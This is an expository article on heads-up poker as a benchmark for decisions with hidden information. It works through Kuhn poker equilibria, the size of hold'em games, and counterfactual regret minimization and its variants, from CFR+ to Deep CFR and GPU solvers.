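# Poker as a benchmark for decisions under hidden information, from counterfactual regret minimization to language-model players

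## The game, the hidden cards and what a good strategy is

Texas Hold'em is a card game in which players bet on hands that are partly hidden from their opponents. Its two-player form, called heads-up, has been a standard test since the early 2000s for computer programs that must make decisions with incomplete information. A player cannot see the opponent's cards, and the opponent may be bluffing, which means betting on a weak hand in the hope that the other player gives up. In chess, checkers and Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board. Researchers first wrote programs that played only poker and computed their strategies with methods such as counterfactual regret minimization. More recently, they have had general-purpose language models play. The rules and the standard of good play are the same for both kinds of player.

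### The rules and the units

Two players play a long series of hands. Before each deal, both put chips into the pot, which the winner takes. The player in the dealer position pays the small blind, and the other pays the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards (the hole cards), and the first round of betting follows (the pre-flop). Three public cards come next, face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. If both players remain in the hand after the last round of betting, they show their hole cards (the showdown). The player who can make the better five-card hand from their two hole cards and the five public cards wins the pot, and equal hands split it. The dealer position then passes to the other player.

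On each turn, a player can fold, call or raise. Folding gives up the hand and every chip already in the pot. Calling matches the opponent's last bet. When there is nothing to match, calling adds no chips and is known as a check. Raising puts in more than a call requires, so the opponent has to respond. The first raise of a round is called a bet. The dealer acts first before the flop and last in every later round. Acting last is an advantage because the dealer sees what the other player did before deciding.

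Limit poker fixes the bet sizes. *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* (Billings, Papp and colleagues) uses the example of a $10/$20 game, in which every bet or raise is $10 in the first two rounds and $20 in the last two, usually with no more than three raises a round. No-limit poker lets a player bet any whole number of chips up to the entire stack, as long as the bet is no smaller than the big blind or the previous bet of the round. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a program that beat professionals at the no-limit game, describes the usual research format, in which the big blind is 100 chips and both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Resetting the stacks makes each hand an independent sample of the same game.

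Stakes vary, so players count winnings in big blinds (bb). They quote big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100), while researchers mostly quote thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). One bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand.

A program's losses can be compared with those of a player who folds every hand. That player loses half a big blind as dealer and a whole one in the other seat, provided that the opponent never folds first. The average over the two seats is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 bb per hand, or 750 mbb/hand, or 75 bb/100. A program that loses more than this would do better to fold every hand. For comparison, Moravčík and colleagues give 50 mbb/hand as the margin a professional should aim for.

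### From one decision to a whole strategy

The simplest poker calculation is the expected value of an action, which is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. In an example from Billings and colleagues, the opponent bets $20 on the river, bringing the pot to $100. A player with a 20% chance of holding the better hand should call, because the call loses $20 four times in five and wins $100 once in five, for an average profit of $4. If the pot held only $60, the same call would lose $4 on average.

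The arithmetic is easy once the 20% is known. Most of the skill in poker is in finding that number, which depends on which hands the opponent would have bet. Before the flop, the opponent may hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards from the 50 that the player cannot see. On the river, 990 possible pairs remain. Each possibility is a different state of the game. Game theorists call a group of states that the player cannot tell apart an information set. The player has to use the same strategy in every state in the set.

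A player's range is the set of hands the player may hold at a given point, with the probability of each. The hands start out equally likely, but every action changes their probabilities. If an opponent raises with most strong hands and few weak ones, a raise makes strong hands more likely. Anyone who knows the opponent's strategy can calculate the new probabilities exactly with Bayes' rule.

In poker research, a strategy is a complete plan that gives a probability to every legal action at every information set, including those that never come up in a particular match. A strategy is mixed if some of these probabilities lie strictly between zero and one, so that the player sometimes bets and sometimes checks with the same cards after the same betting.

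The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that wins the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Poker players call this "game-theory optimal" play, or GTO. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its best response than an equilibrium strategy does against its own. It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for every other.

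Ignoring the casino's fee, two-player poker is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one side wins, the other loses. In such a game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and spends equal time in both seats will at least break even on average against any opponent. If the dealer wins an average of v when both sides play an equilibrium, the opponent wins an average of −v. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to the dealer's, so no other strategy earns the opponent more than −v, and the dealer averages at least v against anyone. By the same reasoning, the equilibrium strategy for the other seat averages at least −v. Over equal time in both seats, the player therefore averages at least (v − v)/2 = 0. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls this guarantee arguably the most appealing property of optimal play, because a programmer can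 aim for it without knowing who the opponent will be.

This guarantee against losing applies only on average, so bad cards can still lose a match. It also doesn't ensure large wins. Rubin and Watson (2011) point out in *Computer poker*, a review of the field, that a near-equilibrium player wins less from weak opponents than a player who models and exploits their habits. But exploiting opponents this way makes a player exploitable too, especially if the model is wrong.

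With three players the argument fails because one opponent's failure to gain no longer means that the other players don't lose. An opponent who deviates from equilibrium still cannot gain by it, but I may lose chips to the third player as a result. Two opponents may also change their play together, and the definition of an equilibrium covers only changes that one player makes alone.

### Kuhn poker, worked in full

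Real poker is far too large to solve by hand. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced it to a game small enough to solve on one sheet of paper. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players antes one chip and receives one card. The first player may bet one chip or pass. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante, or calls, and the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other. After a pass, the second player may also pass, and the player with the higher card wins one chip, or may bet, and the first player must then call or fold. Each player has six information sets, one for each card in each of two betting situations.

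Kuhn found every equilibrium. The second player has exactly one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has a whole family of them, governed by a single number α that can take any value from 0 to 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a program that learns to exploit weak opponents, lists the family in this form:

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | bet with probability α | pass | bet with probability 3α |
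| First player, facing a bet after passing | fold | call with probability α + 1/3 | call |
| Second player, after a pass | bet with probability 1/3 | pass | bet |
| Second player, facing a bet | fold | call with probability 1/3 | call |

Several entries need no calculation. Players never call with a jack, because it cannot win a showdown, and never fold a king, because it cannot lose one. Betting with a queen gains nothing, because the opponent will fold a jack and call with a king. The remaining numbers follow from what Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, call the principle of indifference. Each player mixes actions in the proportion that gives the opponent the same expected payoff from either choice.

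A second player holding a queen calls a bet with some probability c. A first player who passes with a jack always loses 1 chip. If the first player bluffs instead, a second player with a king calls and wins 2 chips, while one with a queen folds with probability 1 − c, losing 1 chip, and calls with probability c, winning 2. The bluff is therefore worth −2 against a king and (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c against a queen. The average of the two is (−1 − 3c)/2, which equals −1, the same as passing, when c = 1/3. If the second player called with a queen less often than that, the first player would do better by bluffing with every jack.

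The second player's bluffs work the same way. After a pass, the second player bets a jack with probability b. A first player who passed with a queen and faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king. Since the second player always bets a king, calling is worth (2b − 2)/(b + 1) on average, which equals the −1 from folding when b = 1/3.

So the second player bets one jack as a bluff for every three kings. The first player's opening bets have the same ratio, α to 3α, because of the odds on a call. A player who calls risks one chip to win three (the two antes and the bet), so calling breaks even when one bet in four is a bluff, as it is at this ratio.

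The first player's last number, α + 1/3, rises with α for a related reason. A player who bets kings more often at the start passes with them less often, so a pass suggests a weaker hand. The first player then has to call more often with a queen to keep the second player from profiting by bluffing.

The value of the game is the first player's average result over the six possible deals. It is the same for every α, and the arithmetic is shortest with α = 0. In that case, a first player with the jack loses 1 chip against either card. With the queen, the first player wins an average of 2/3 of a chip against the jack and loses 4/3 against the king. With the king, the first player wins 4/3 against the jack and 1 against the queen. These results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributes the first player's disadvantage to having to take the initiative. Players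 who alternate seats average zero, which is the baseline *AlphaExploitem* uses when its program plays against an equilibrium strategy.

Kuhn's payoff matrix lets us calculate how much a player loses by never bluffing. If the second player bets after a pass only with a king, the first player can fold every queen to a bet, knowing that it is beaten, and can open with every king. Even if the second player calls with the best possible frequency, their result drops from a gain of 1/18 of a chip per hand to a loss of 1/18, so this strategy has an exploitability of 1/9. If the first player opens with every king but never with a jack, the second player can fold queens to the opening bet and bluff with jacks after a pass, knowing that the first player does not have the king. At best, the first player then loses 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice the equilibrium loss. The first player can give up bluffing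 without losing more than at equilibrium only by never opening with a king either, which is the equilibrium strategy at α = 0.

These losses appear only when the opponent adjusts. Against a first player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy, a second player who never bluffs still wins 1/18 per hand, because that strategy makes bluffing and passing with a jack equally good. Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy a "mistake" only if some optimal opponent would punish it, so by their definition never bluffing from the second seat is not a mistake. A strategy can therefore look sound against an equilibrium player and still have a weakness that a best response would exploit.

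The amount of bluffing also depends on the stakes. Kuhn found that when the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player has a single optimal strategy, which is to open with every king and bluff with some jacks. When the bet is between one and two antes, the first player never bluffs and always passes with a king to trap the second player. When the bet is at least twice the ante, betting only with kings is an optimal strategy for the second player, and the game's value is zero.

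Kuhn poker also shows how the guarantee fails with more than two players. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes a three-player version, with an ace added to the deck, that has a known infinite family of equilibria. Duane Szafron, Richard Gibson and Nathan Sturtevant, who published that family in 2013, found that the player in the second seat can shift winnings between the other two without leaving equilibrium. The second seat itself loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand however the winnings are split. Suppose a player uses an equilibrium strategy and rotates through all three seats. When this player sits first, the opponent in the second seat can choose the split that is worst for the first seat, and when this player sits third, the split that is worst for the third. The average results of the three seats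 add up to zero under any single split, so they add up to less than zero when the first and third seats are each given their worst split. The rotating player then loses on average, even though all three players follow an equilibrium in every hand.

### Why researchers chose poker

Bluffing first drew mathematicians to poker. Émile Borel and John von Neumann, two founders of game theory, both wanted to know whether bluffing had a rational basis or was only psychology. In their models, each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 instead of cards, and only the first player may bet. In Borel's version, from 1938, a first player who does not bet forfeits the ante. Von Neumann's version, which he published with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is closer to real poker because a first player who does not bet checks, and the higher number wins the antes.

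Ferguson and Ferguson rederive both solutions. For a bet the size of the pot in von Neumann's game, the first player should bet with numbers above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with everything between. The second player should call above 5/9. The first player bluffs with the worst hands because middling hands can win a showdown after a check, and bluffing would waste that chance. Hands that would lose whenever the opponent calls all work equally well as bluffs. The proportion of bluffs again depends on the size of the bet. At pot size there is one bluff for every two strong bets, against one for every three in Kuhn poker, where the bet is half the pot and a call costs less.

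Von Neumann thought bluffing was part of real life as well as card games, and that chess was unlike real life in this respect. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) quotes his remark that "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

Computer scientists came to poker much later, partly out of dissatisfaction with chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million positions per second. The next year, Billings and colleagues argued that the match had only confirmed what brute-force search could do, and that researchers would learn more from other games. Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of poker*, wrote that a program has to cope with probabilistic knowledge, risk, possible deception, and opponents whose habits it must learn. Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer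 Poker*, added that some outcomes are never revealed. A player who folds doesn't have to show their cards, so the opponent may never find out whether a bluff worked or a strong hand won as much as it should have.

Poker is also convenient to study. Its rules are exact, and the score is part of the game. The two-player form has a well-defined target, the equilibrium, and a well-defined distance from it, the exploitability, even where nobody can yet compute either. Strong human opponents are easy to find because professionals make a living from the game. Bowling and colleagues note that a program first won a meaningful match against poker professionals 17 years after one first won a game against the world champion at checkers.

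These reasons are in some tension. Billings and colleagues regarded modelling the opponent as essential to high performance, and their program also played at full tables. Equilibrium play doesn't model the opponent, and its guarantee holds only for two players. Much of the later research aimed for equilibrium, a target researchers could define, and set opponent modelling aside.

The deeper difference from chess is that a poker situation has no fixed value. A chess program can look some moves ahead and score the positions it reaches, because the value of a position doesn't depend on how the players got there. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with a queen after passing is worth −2 chips if the opponent never bluffs, −1 if the opponent bluffs with a third of the jacks, and 0 if the opponent bluffs with all of them. The card, the bet and the pot are the same in all three cases, but the value changes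 with how the opponent would play a jack, even though the opponent may not hold one. How often the opponent should bluff depends in turn on how often the player calls with a queen. Moravčík and colleagues give this circularity as the reason a poker situation is hard to reason about in isolation.

A good poker strategy needs randomness because the cards are hidden. Schmid notes that games without hidden information always have an optimal strategy without randomness. A perfect chess player could announce every reply in advance and lose nothing, but if a poker player always acted the same way with the same cards, opponents could infer the cards from the actions.

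### How large the game is

The size of a poker game determines whether anyone can find the strategy that theory recommends. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) calculates the size of the two-player games in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research programs had competed since 2006. For each round of the limit game, the number of information sets is the number of card combinations a player can see multiplied by the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision. Before the flop, 1,326 possible pairs of hole cards and 8 betting sequences give 10,608 information sets. The river has about 56 billion combinations of private and public cards and 5,670 betting sequences, so it contains nearly all of the game's information sets.

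No-limit games can't be divided as neatly, because an early bet changes how much a player can bet later. Johanson wrote a program that counts the ways to reach each combination of remaining stack and outstanding bet without visiting every branch.

| Game | Stack in big blinds | Game states | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | large enough for every bet | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ |
| No-limit, $1–$2 blinds, $400 stack | 200 | 1.38 × 10⁵¹ | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ |
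| No-limit, $1–$2 blinds, $1,000 stack | 500 | 7.16 × 10⁷⁵ | 7.23 × 10⁷² |
| No-limit, $50–$100 blinds, $20,000 stack | 200 | 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ |

Johanson puts chess at about 10⁴⁷ states and backgammon at 10²⁰. The limit game is smaller than either, yet it took until 2015 for a program, Cepheus, to play so close to perfectly that its makers called the game essentially solved. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer doubted that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

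The figure of 10¹⁶⁴ depends heavily on how finely players can divide their bets. Two of the no-limit games in the table have stacks of 200 big blinds and differ only in this respect, yet one has more than 10¹¹³ times as many states as the other. Most of that growth adds very little strategy. As Johanson observed, a program with a $20,000 stack probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. But the growth does rule out solving the game directly. He estimated that a standard run of counterfactual regret minimization would need 523 terabytes of memory for the limit game and about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes for the largest no-limit one (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

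## How counterfactual regret minimization computes a strategy

Kuhn could solve his three-card game by hand because each player has only six information sets. For larger games, researchers at first used linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The linear program grows in proportion to the number of game states, so they had to shrink hold'em to about 10⁷ states to solve it. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead approximates an equilibrium by self-play. A program plays both sides of the game many times, and after each pass it shifts every decision towards the actions that would have earned more. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and reported solutions to simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 10¹² states, a hundred times as many as any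 earlier method could handle.

### Regret and regret matching

Regret measures how much more a player would have earned, looking back, by using one fixed alternative all along. Over T rounds of play, the average regret of player i is

Rᵢ = (1/T) · maxₛ Σₜ [uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(σᵗ)]

Here σᵗ is the pair of strategies in round t, σ₋ᵢᵗ is the opponent's strategy in that pair, uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, and s is any single strategy that player i could have used in every round. A method of choosing strategies minimizes regret if Rᵢ tends to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

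Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, sets the probability of each action in a single repeated choice. For each action, the player keeps a running total of what the action would have earned minus what the player's mix of actions earned. In the next round, the player chooses only among actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. With totals of 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, the player would raise with probability 3/4 and call with probability 1/4. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random among all the actions.

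The rule limits how fast regret can accumulate. Let R⁺(a) be the total regret for action a, or zero if that total is negative, and let r(a) be the regret that the next round adds. The average of r(a), weighted by the player's probabilities, is always zero because regret is measured against the player's own mixture of actions. Those probabilities are proportional to R⁺(a), so the sum of R⁺(a)·r(a) over all actions is also zero. These products are the cross terms when the updated totals are squared, so the sum of the squared positive totals grows by at most the sum of r(a)². With A actions and a payoff range of Δ, that is at most AΔ² per round. After T rounds, no total can exceed Δ√(AT), so the average regret is at most Δ√A/√T, a bound that halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

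### From one choice to a whole game

CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set rather than one copy over complete strategies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Each copy needs a value for every action, which depends on how the players reached that information set and on what they will do next.

The reach probability of a state is the chance that play arrives at it, the product of the probabilities of all the actions and cards on the way. It splits into the player's own contribution, πᵢ, and everyone else's, π₋ᵢ, which covers the opponent's actions and the deal. The counterfactual value of action a at information set I uses only the second part:

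vᵢ(I, a) = Σₕ π₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h, a)

The sum runs over the states h in I, and uᵢ(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking a in state h if both players then follow their current strategies. The value is counterfactual because it treats the player as having tried to reach I. The practical reason, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that the regrets keep changing even at information sets the player rarely visits. If the player's own probability of reaching I counted, a player who had stopped raising would never learn how to play after a raise. The factor π₋ᵢ also accounts for the opponent's range, since hands the opponent would seldom have bet carry little weight.

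Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, divide one iteration into four steps:

1. Working forward from the deal, multiply probabilities to find the reach of every state.
2. Working back from the ends of the hands, compute vᵢ(I, a) for each action, and the value vᵢ(I) of the current mixture.
3. Add vᵢ(I, a) − vᵢ(I) to the running regret of each action.
4. Use regret matching to set the next strategy at every information set, and add the current strategy to a second running total.

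All regrets start at zero, so the first strategy is uniform. The program uses the second total to compute its output, the average strategy over all iterations. At each information set, it weights each iteration's strategy by πᵢ, the player's own probability of reaching that set in that iteration. Suppose a player always raises in one iteration and never raises in the next. The player can face decisions after that raise only under the first strategy, so only that strategy's choices there should count in the average.

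### One update in Kuhn poker

The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. In the first iteration, both players choose uniformly at random. The first player holds either the jack or the king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6, and the first player bets half the time, so π₋ᵢ is 1/12 for both states. Calling wins two chips from the jack and loses two to the king, so its counterfactual value is 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Folding loses one chip in either state, so its value is −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. The current strategy mixes the two equally and is worth −1/12. Calling has a regret of +1/12 and folding a regret of −1/12. Only calling has a positive total regret, so from the second iteration the player always calls a bet with the queen.

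The update overshoots, since at equilibrium the second player calls with only one queen in three. It was the right correction against the uniform opponent, because half of that opponent's bets were bluffs, but the first player also updates. A uniform second player folds to half of all bets, so bluffing with a jack has a regret of +1/8, and the first player bets every jack in the second iteration. By then the second player calls with every queen and every king, so each bluff loses two chips, while passing would have lost one. The total regret for passing with a jack rises from −1/8 to 5/24, while the total for betting stays at 3/24, so the first player bluffs with only 3/8 of the jacks in the third iteration.

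Each player keeps adjusting to a strategy that the other has already changed. The latest strategies can therefore keep swinging around the equilibrium, while their average settles over many iterations because the swings cancel. After only three iterations, the average rate of calling with a queen is (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6, which is further from the equilibrium rate of 1/3 than the uniform strategy's 1/2.

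### Why the average approaches an equilibrium

Two theorems connect the regret at single information sets to the quality of the whole strategy. The first bounds a player's overall regret by the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets:

Rᵢ ≤ Σ_I Rᵢ⁺(I)

where Rᵢ⁺(I) is the average regret for the best single action at I, or zero if that is negative. The argument runs backwards through the hand. At a player's last decision, the most that a different plan could have gained is the regret for the best action there. One decision earlier, it is the gain from a better action now plus the gains from better actions at the information sets that may follow. Counterfactual values already include the probability that the opponent and the cards lead to each of those sets, so the gains simply add up. This requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own cards and actions. It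 doesn't require the opponent to play well or to use the same method.

Combining this with the bound for regret matching gives Rᵢ ≤ Δ·|Iᵢ|·√A/√T, where |Iᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets and A is now the largest number of actions available at any one of them.

By the other theorem, if the two players' average regrets, R₁ and R₂, are both below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. By the definition of regret, the best response to the second player's average strategy earns R₁ more than the first player earned on average during self-play. Likewise, the best response to the first player's average strategy earns R₂ more than the second player did. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' actual earnings cancel out, so the two best responses together earn R₁ + R₂, which is less than 2ε and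 would be zero at an exact equilibrium. With three players, each player's regret still shrinks, but the earnings no longer cancel in this way, and low regret doesn't imply a Nash equilibrium.

The bound is very loose. In Kuhn poker, payoffs range from −2 to 2, and each player has six information sets with two actions each. After 1,000 iterations, the bound on average regret is 4 × 6 × √2/√1000, or about 1.07 chips per hand, which is more than a player would lose by giving up the ante every hand. In the *GPU-CFR* experiments, the average strategy had an exploitability of 0.013 chips after 1,000 iterations of plain CFR.

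### Sampling part of the game

A full pass over the game tree is slow, so Zinkevich and colleagues grouped hands of similar strength, which reduced limit hold'em to 1.65 × 10¹² states. They also sampled a single deal in each iteration. Fixing the deal leaves only 18,496 states and 6,378 information sets, and one processor core completed about 750 iterations per second. By their analysis, sampling reduces the computation per iteration quadratically, while the number of iterations needed grows only linearly.

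After 200 million iterations the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet exploitability was below 13 mbb/hand. Two billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, reduced it to 2.2 mbb/hand. A smaller version with 6.45 × 10⁹ states reached 3.4 mbb/hand in 33 hours. These figures measure exploitability inside the simplified game, where the opponent has to group hands in the same way, so an opponent in the real game could win more.

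In 2009, Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalized the idea as Monte Carlo CFR, which can sample the players' actions as well as the cards. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its two common forms. External sampling tries every action of one player and samples everything else. Outcome sampling follows a single hand from start to finish, so it can learn from played hands without a simulator that explores alternatives. Both methods correct for the probability of sampling each result, so the estimated regrets are right on average.

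Single estimates can still be far off. In the Kuhn example, a call with the queen is worth 0 on average, but a sample shows a gain of 2 chips if the first player holds the jack and a loss of 2 if the first player holds the king. Outcome sampling adds more noise, because if it tries an action one time in fifty, it has to multiply the result by fifty. To reduce this noise, the program can keep a baseline, which is a guess Q of each action's value. For an action it tried with probability p, it uses Q + (result − Q)/p, and for the others it uses Q. These estimates are correct on average for any Q, and when the guess is good, the program divides only a small difference by p. Schmid, who helped develop this technique, reports that it speeds up convergence by orders of magnitude.

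Libratus, a program that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2017, used Monte Carlo CFR to compute its overall strategy. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that the computation typically ran on 196 nodes of a supercomputer. Even at that scale, it covered a simplified version of the game.

### CFR+, discounting and prediction

Other variants keep the full pass but change how they use results from earlier iterations. Plain CFR weights all iterations equally, even though the early ones are the least informative because the players are responding to opponents who play almost at random.

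CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, makes three changes to plain CFR. First, it resets negative regret totals to zero after every update. In the Kuhn example, folding the queen has a total of −5/12 after two iterations, and plain CFR won't fold it again until later iterations have made up the whole deficit, even if the first player stops bluffing. CFR+ starts folding again after the first iteration in which folding does better. Second, it weights iteration t by t when it averages, so the first of 1,000 iterations contributes one part in 500,500 instead of one in 1,000. Third, the players update in turn, so the second responds to the first player's new strategy. Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em, used CFR+, the only variant described here that has solved a full-size hold'em game to that standard.

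Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, shrinks old regrets gradually. After iteration t, it multiplies positive totals by tᵅ/(tᵅ + 1) and negative totals by tᵝ/(tᵝ + 1). CFR+ is the extreme case in which positive totals never shrink and negative totals are reset to zero after each iteration. Brown and Sandholm recommended α = 1.5 and β = 0, and weighted each iteration's contribution to the average strategy by t². With these settings, negative totals halve at every iteration. Positive totals halve after the first iteration but lose only 3% after the tenth.

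Before choosing its next strategy, Predictive CFR+ (Gabriele Farina and colleagues, 2021) adds a prediction of the next regrets to the totals, usually by assuming that they will equal the last ones. It then discards the prediction and stores only the regrets that actually occur. The prediction helps if the opponent's strategy changes slowly.

Li and Huang compared the rules on twelve games, running each for 1,000 iterations. The table gives exploitability, in each game's own units, for Kuhn poker and for a reduced no-limit hold'em subgame that starts on the turn.

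| Rule | Kuhn, simultaneous updates | Kuhn, alternating updates | Turn subgame, simultaneous updates | Turn subgame, alternating updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.21 | 5.3 × 10⁻² |
| CFR+ | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Discounted CFR | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Predictive CFR+ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

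With simultaneous updates, predictive CFR+ did best on eleven of the twelve games. With alternating updates, it did best on six, and discounted CFR did best on the other six, which included both hold'em subgames. A variant's ranking on Kuhn poker is therefore a poor guide to its ranking on hold'em.

### Why taking turns helps

Alternating updates take about twice as much computation per iteration, because each player needs a separate half-update. Li and Huang still found them better in 41 of 48 comparisons after allowing for this. The usual explanation is that the second player sees the first player's next strategy, which amounts to predicting it perfectly.

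Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, tested this explanation by comparing two methods that receive the same new information. Ordinary alternation adds the second player's regret against the new strategy to the running totals. The other method uses that regret only to predict the next move, then discards it. If foresight alone explained the speedup, the two methods should perform alike. On 47 small matrix games, the predictive method ended a median of 33 times further from equilibrium than alternation, not much better than the 41 times for simultaneous updates. Adding half of the new regret to the totals reduced the median gap to less than a factor of two.

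The median distance from equilibrium also rose when the second player's information was only 1% out of date, to 2.6 times its value with current information.

Part of the benefit of alternating updates follows from algebra. With simultaneous updates, the amount that best responses can win against the average strategies is the sum of the players' regrets, as in the theorem above. With alternating updates, and with the first player's average shifted by one iteration, the amount is that sum minus an improvement term. This term adds up how much better each new strategy of the first player does against the opponent's current strategy than the previous one did. Neil Burch and colleagues showed in 2019 that the term is never negative for the regret rule in CFR+. On the matrix games, lower regrets accounted for a median of 60% of the speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. Researchers don't yet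 know why alternation lowers the regrets or whether it guarantees a faster rate of convergence.

After 10,000 iterations of Kuhn poker, alternating updates had brought the average strategies 119 times closer to equilibrium than simultaneous updates had. The factor was 321 in Leduc poker, a small research game with two betting rounds, but only 3 to 8 in three versions of liar's dice. The study did not test hold'em, and the liar's dice results make it hard to guess how large the effect would be in that game.

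### Can the latest strategy replace the average?

Storing the average strategy takes a second table as large as the table of regrets. A program could do without the second table if its latest strategy converged, which researchers call last-iterate convergence. The regret rules in CFR+ and predictive CFR+ don't guarantee this, and their latest strategies can cycle even while the averages converge. In a family of two-action games, Li and Huang found that alternating updates kept each player's latest probabilities within 0.04 of equilibrium throughout the second half of a million iterations. The rival method that discarded its predictions kept jumping to pure strategies, with errors of 0.52 to 0.71.

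Recent work modifies regret matching to obtain better guarantees. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that a version of CFR can keep total regret below a constant however long it runs. Average regret then falls in proportion to 1/T, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times the iterations, rather than the hundred times required by the older 1/√T bound. The paper also proves best-iterate convergence, which means that at least one of the first T strategies, though not necessarily the last, is within order 1/√T of equilibrium.

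*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) is about the convergence of the latest strategy. Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration, so it eventually falls faster than any fixed power of 1/T. Li and Huang note that such a result depends on an additional technical condition. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) studies a version that evaluates the game once per iteration, and *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) is about adjusting the rewards to achieve the same kind of convergence. A programmer can't estimate how long hold'em would take from a linear rate alone, because the constant factor may be very close to one in a large game.

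### Neural networks in place of tables

Every method so far stores numbers for each action at each information set, which is impossible for full no-limit hold'em. Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead trains a neural network to estimate the regrets. In each iteration, the program samples parts of the game and stores the regrets from them. It then trains the network from scratch on a sample of the regrets from all iterations so far. The network can generalize to hands it has never seen. At the end, a second network learns the average strategy from a separate store of past strategies.

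This design works for plain CFR, whose totals are sums over all iterations, and it can also weight later iterations more heavily. It doesn't work for CFR+ or the discounted and predictive variants, because they clip or shrink the previous total before adding to it, and the result can't be recovered from a pool of old samples. Xu and colleagues therefore train each new network on the clipped and discounted output of the previous one plus the newly sampled regrets. They also leave out the opponent's reach probability, which can be tiny late in a hand and would make the regrets vary by many orders of magnitude. A third network supplies a baseline that reduces sampling noise.

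The two resulting methods converged faster than earlier networks on most of eight small games. Xu and colleagues also trained both methods on flop hold'em, a shortened game that ends after the flop betting, and had them play 20,000 matches against five programs that follow fixed rules. The new methods won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average. A version of Deep CFR limited to sampling single hands lost 7.8, and DREAM, an earlier method with a baseline, lost 2.0.

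The paper compares these winnings with a win rate of five chips per hand, which counts as a large skill gap between professionals. That figure comes from no-limit play with a big blind of 100 chips, against opponents who adapt. Winnings against fixed-rule opponents in a shorter game show that one method learned more than another from the same number of hands. They don't measure exploitability, which the paper reports only for the small games.

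### Faster hardware

CFR long ran faster on ordinary processors than on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks. Each iteration consists of many small steps that follow links through the game tree, and a GPU spends most of its time starting each step. Kim and Sandholm rewrote the passes through the tree as multiplications of sparse matrices, for which GPUs have efficient routines. They tested seven games, from Kuhn poker up to a version of battleship with tens of millions of nodes. On the largest, their solver ran about 4,100 times as fast as the C++ version in OpenSpiel, a widely used research library. On Kuhn poker their solver was 360 times slower, and on Leduc it took about twice as long, because these games are too small to use much of a GPU's capacity.

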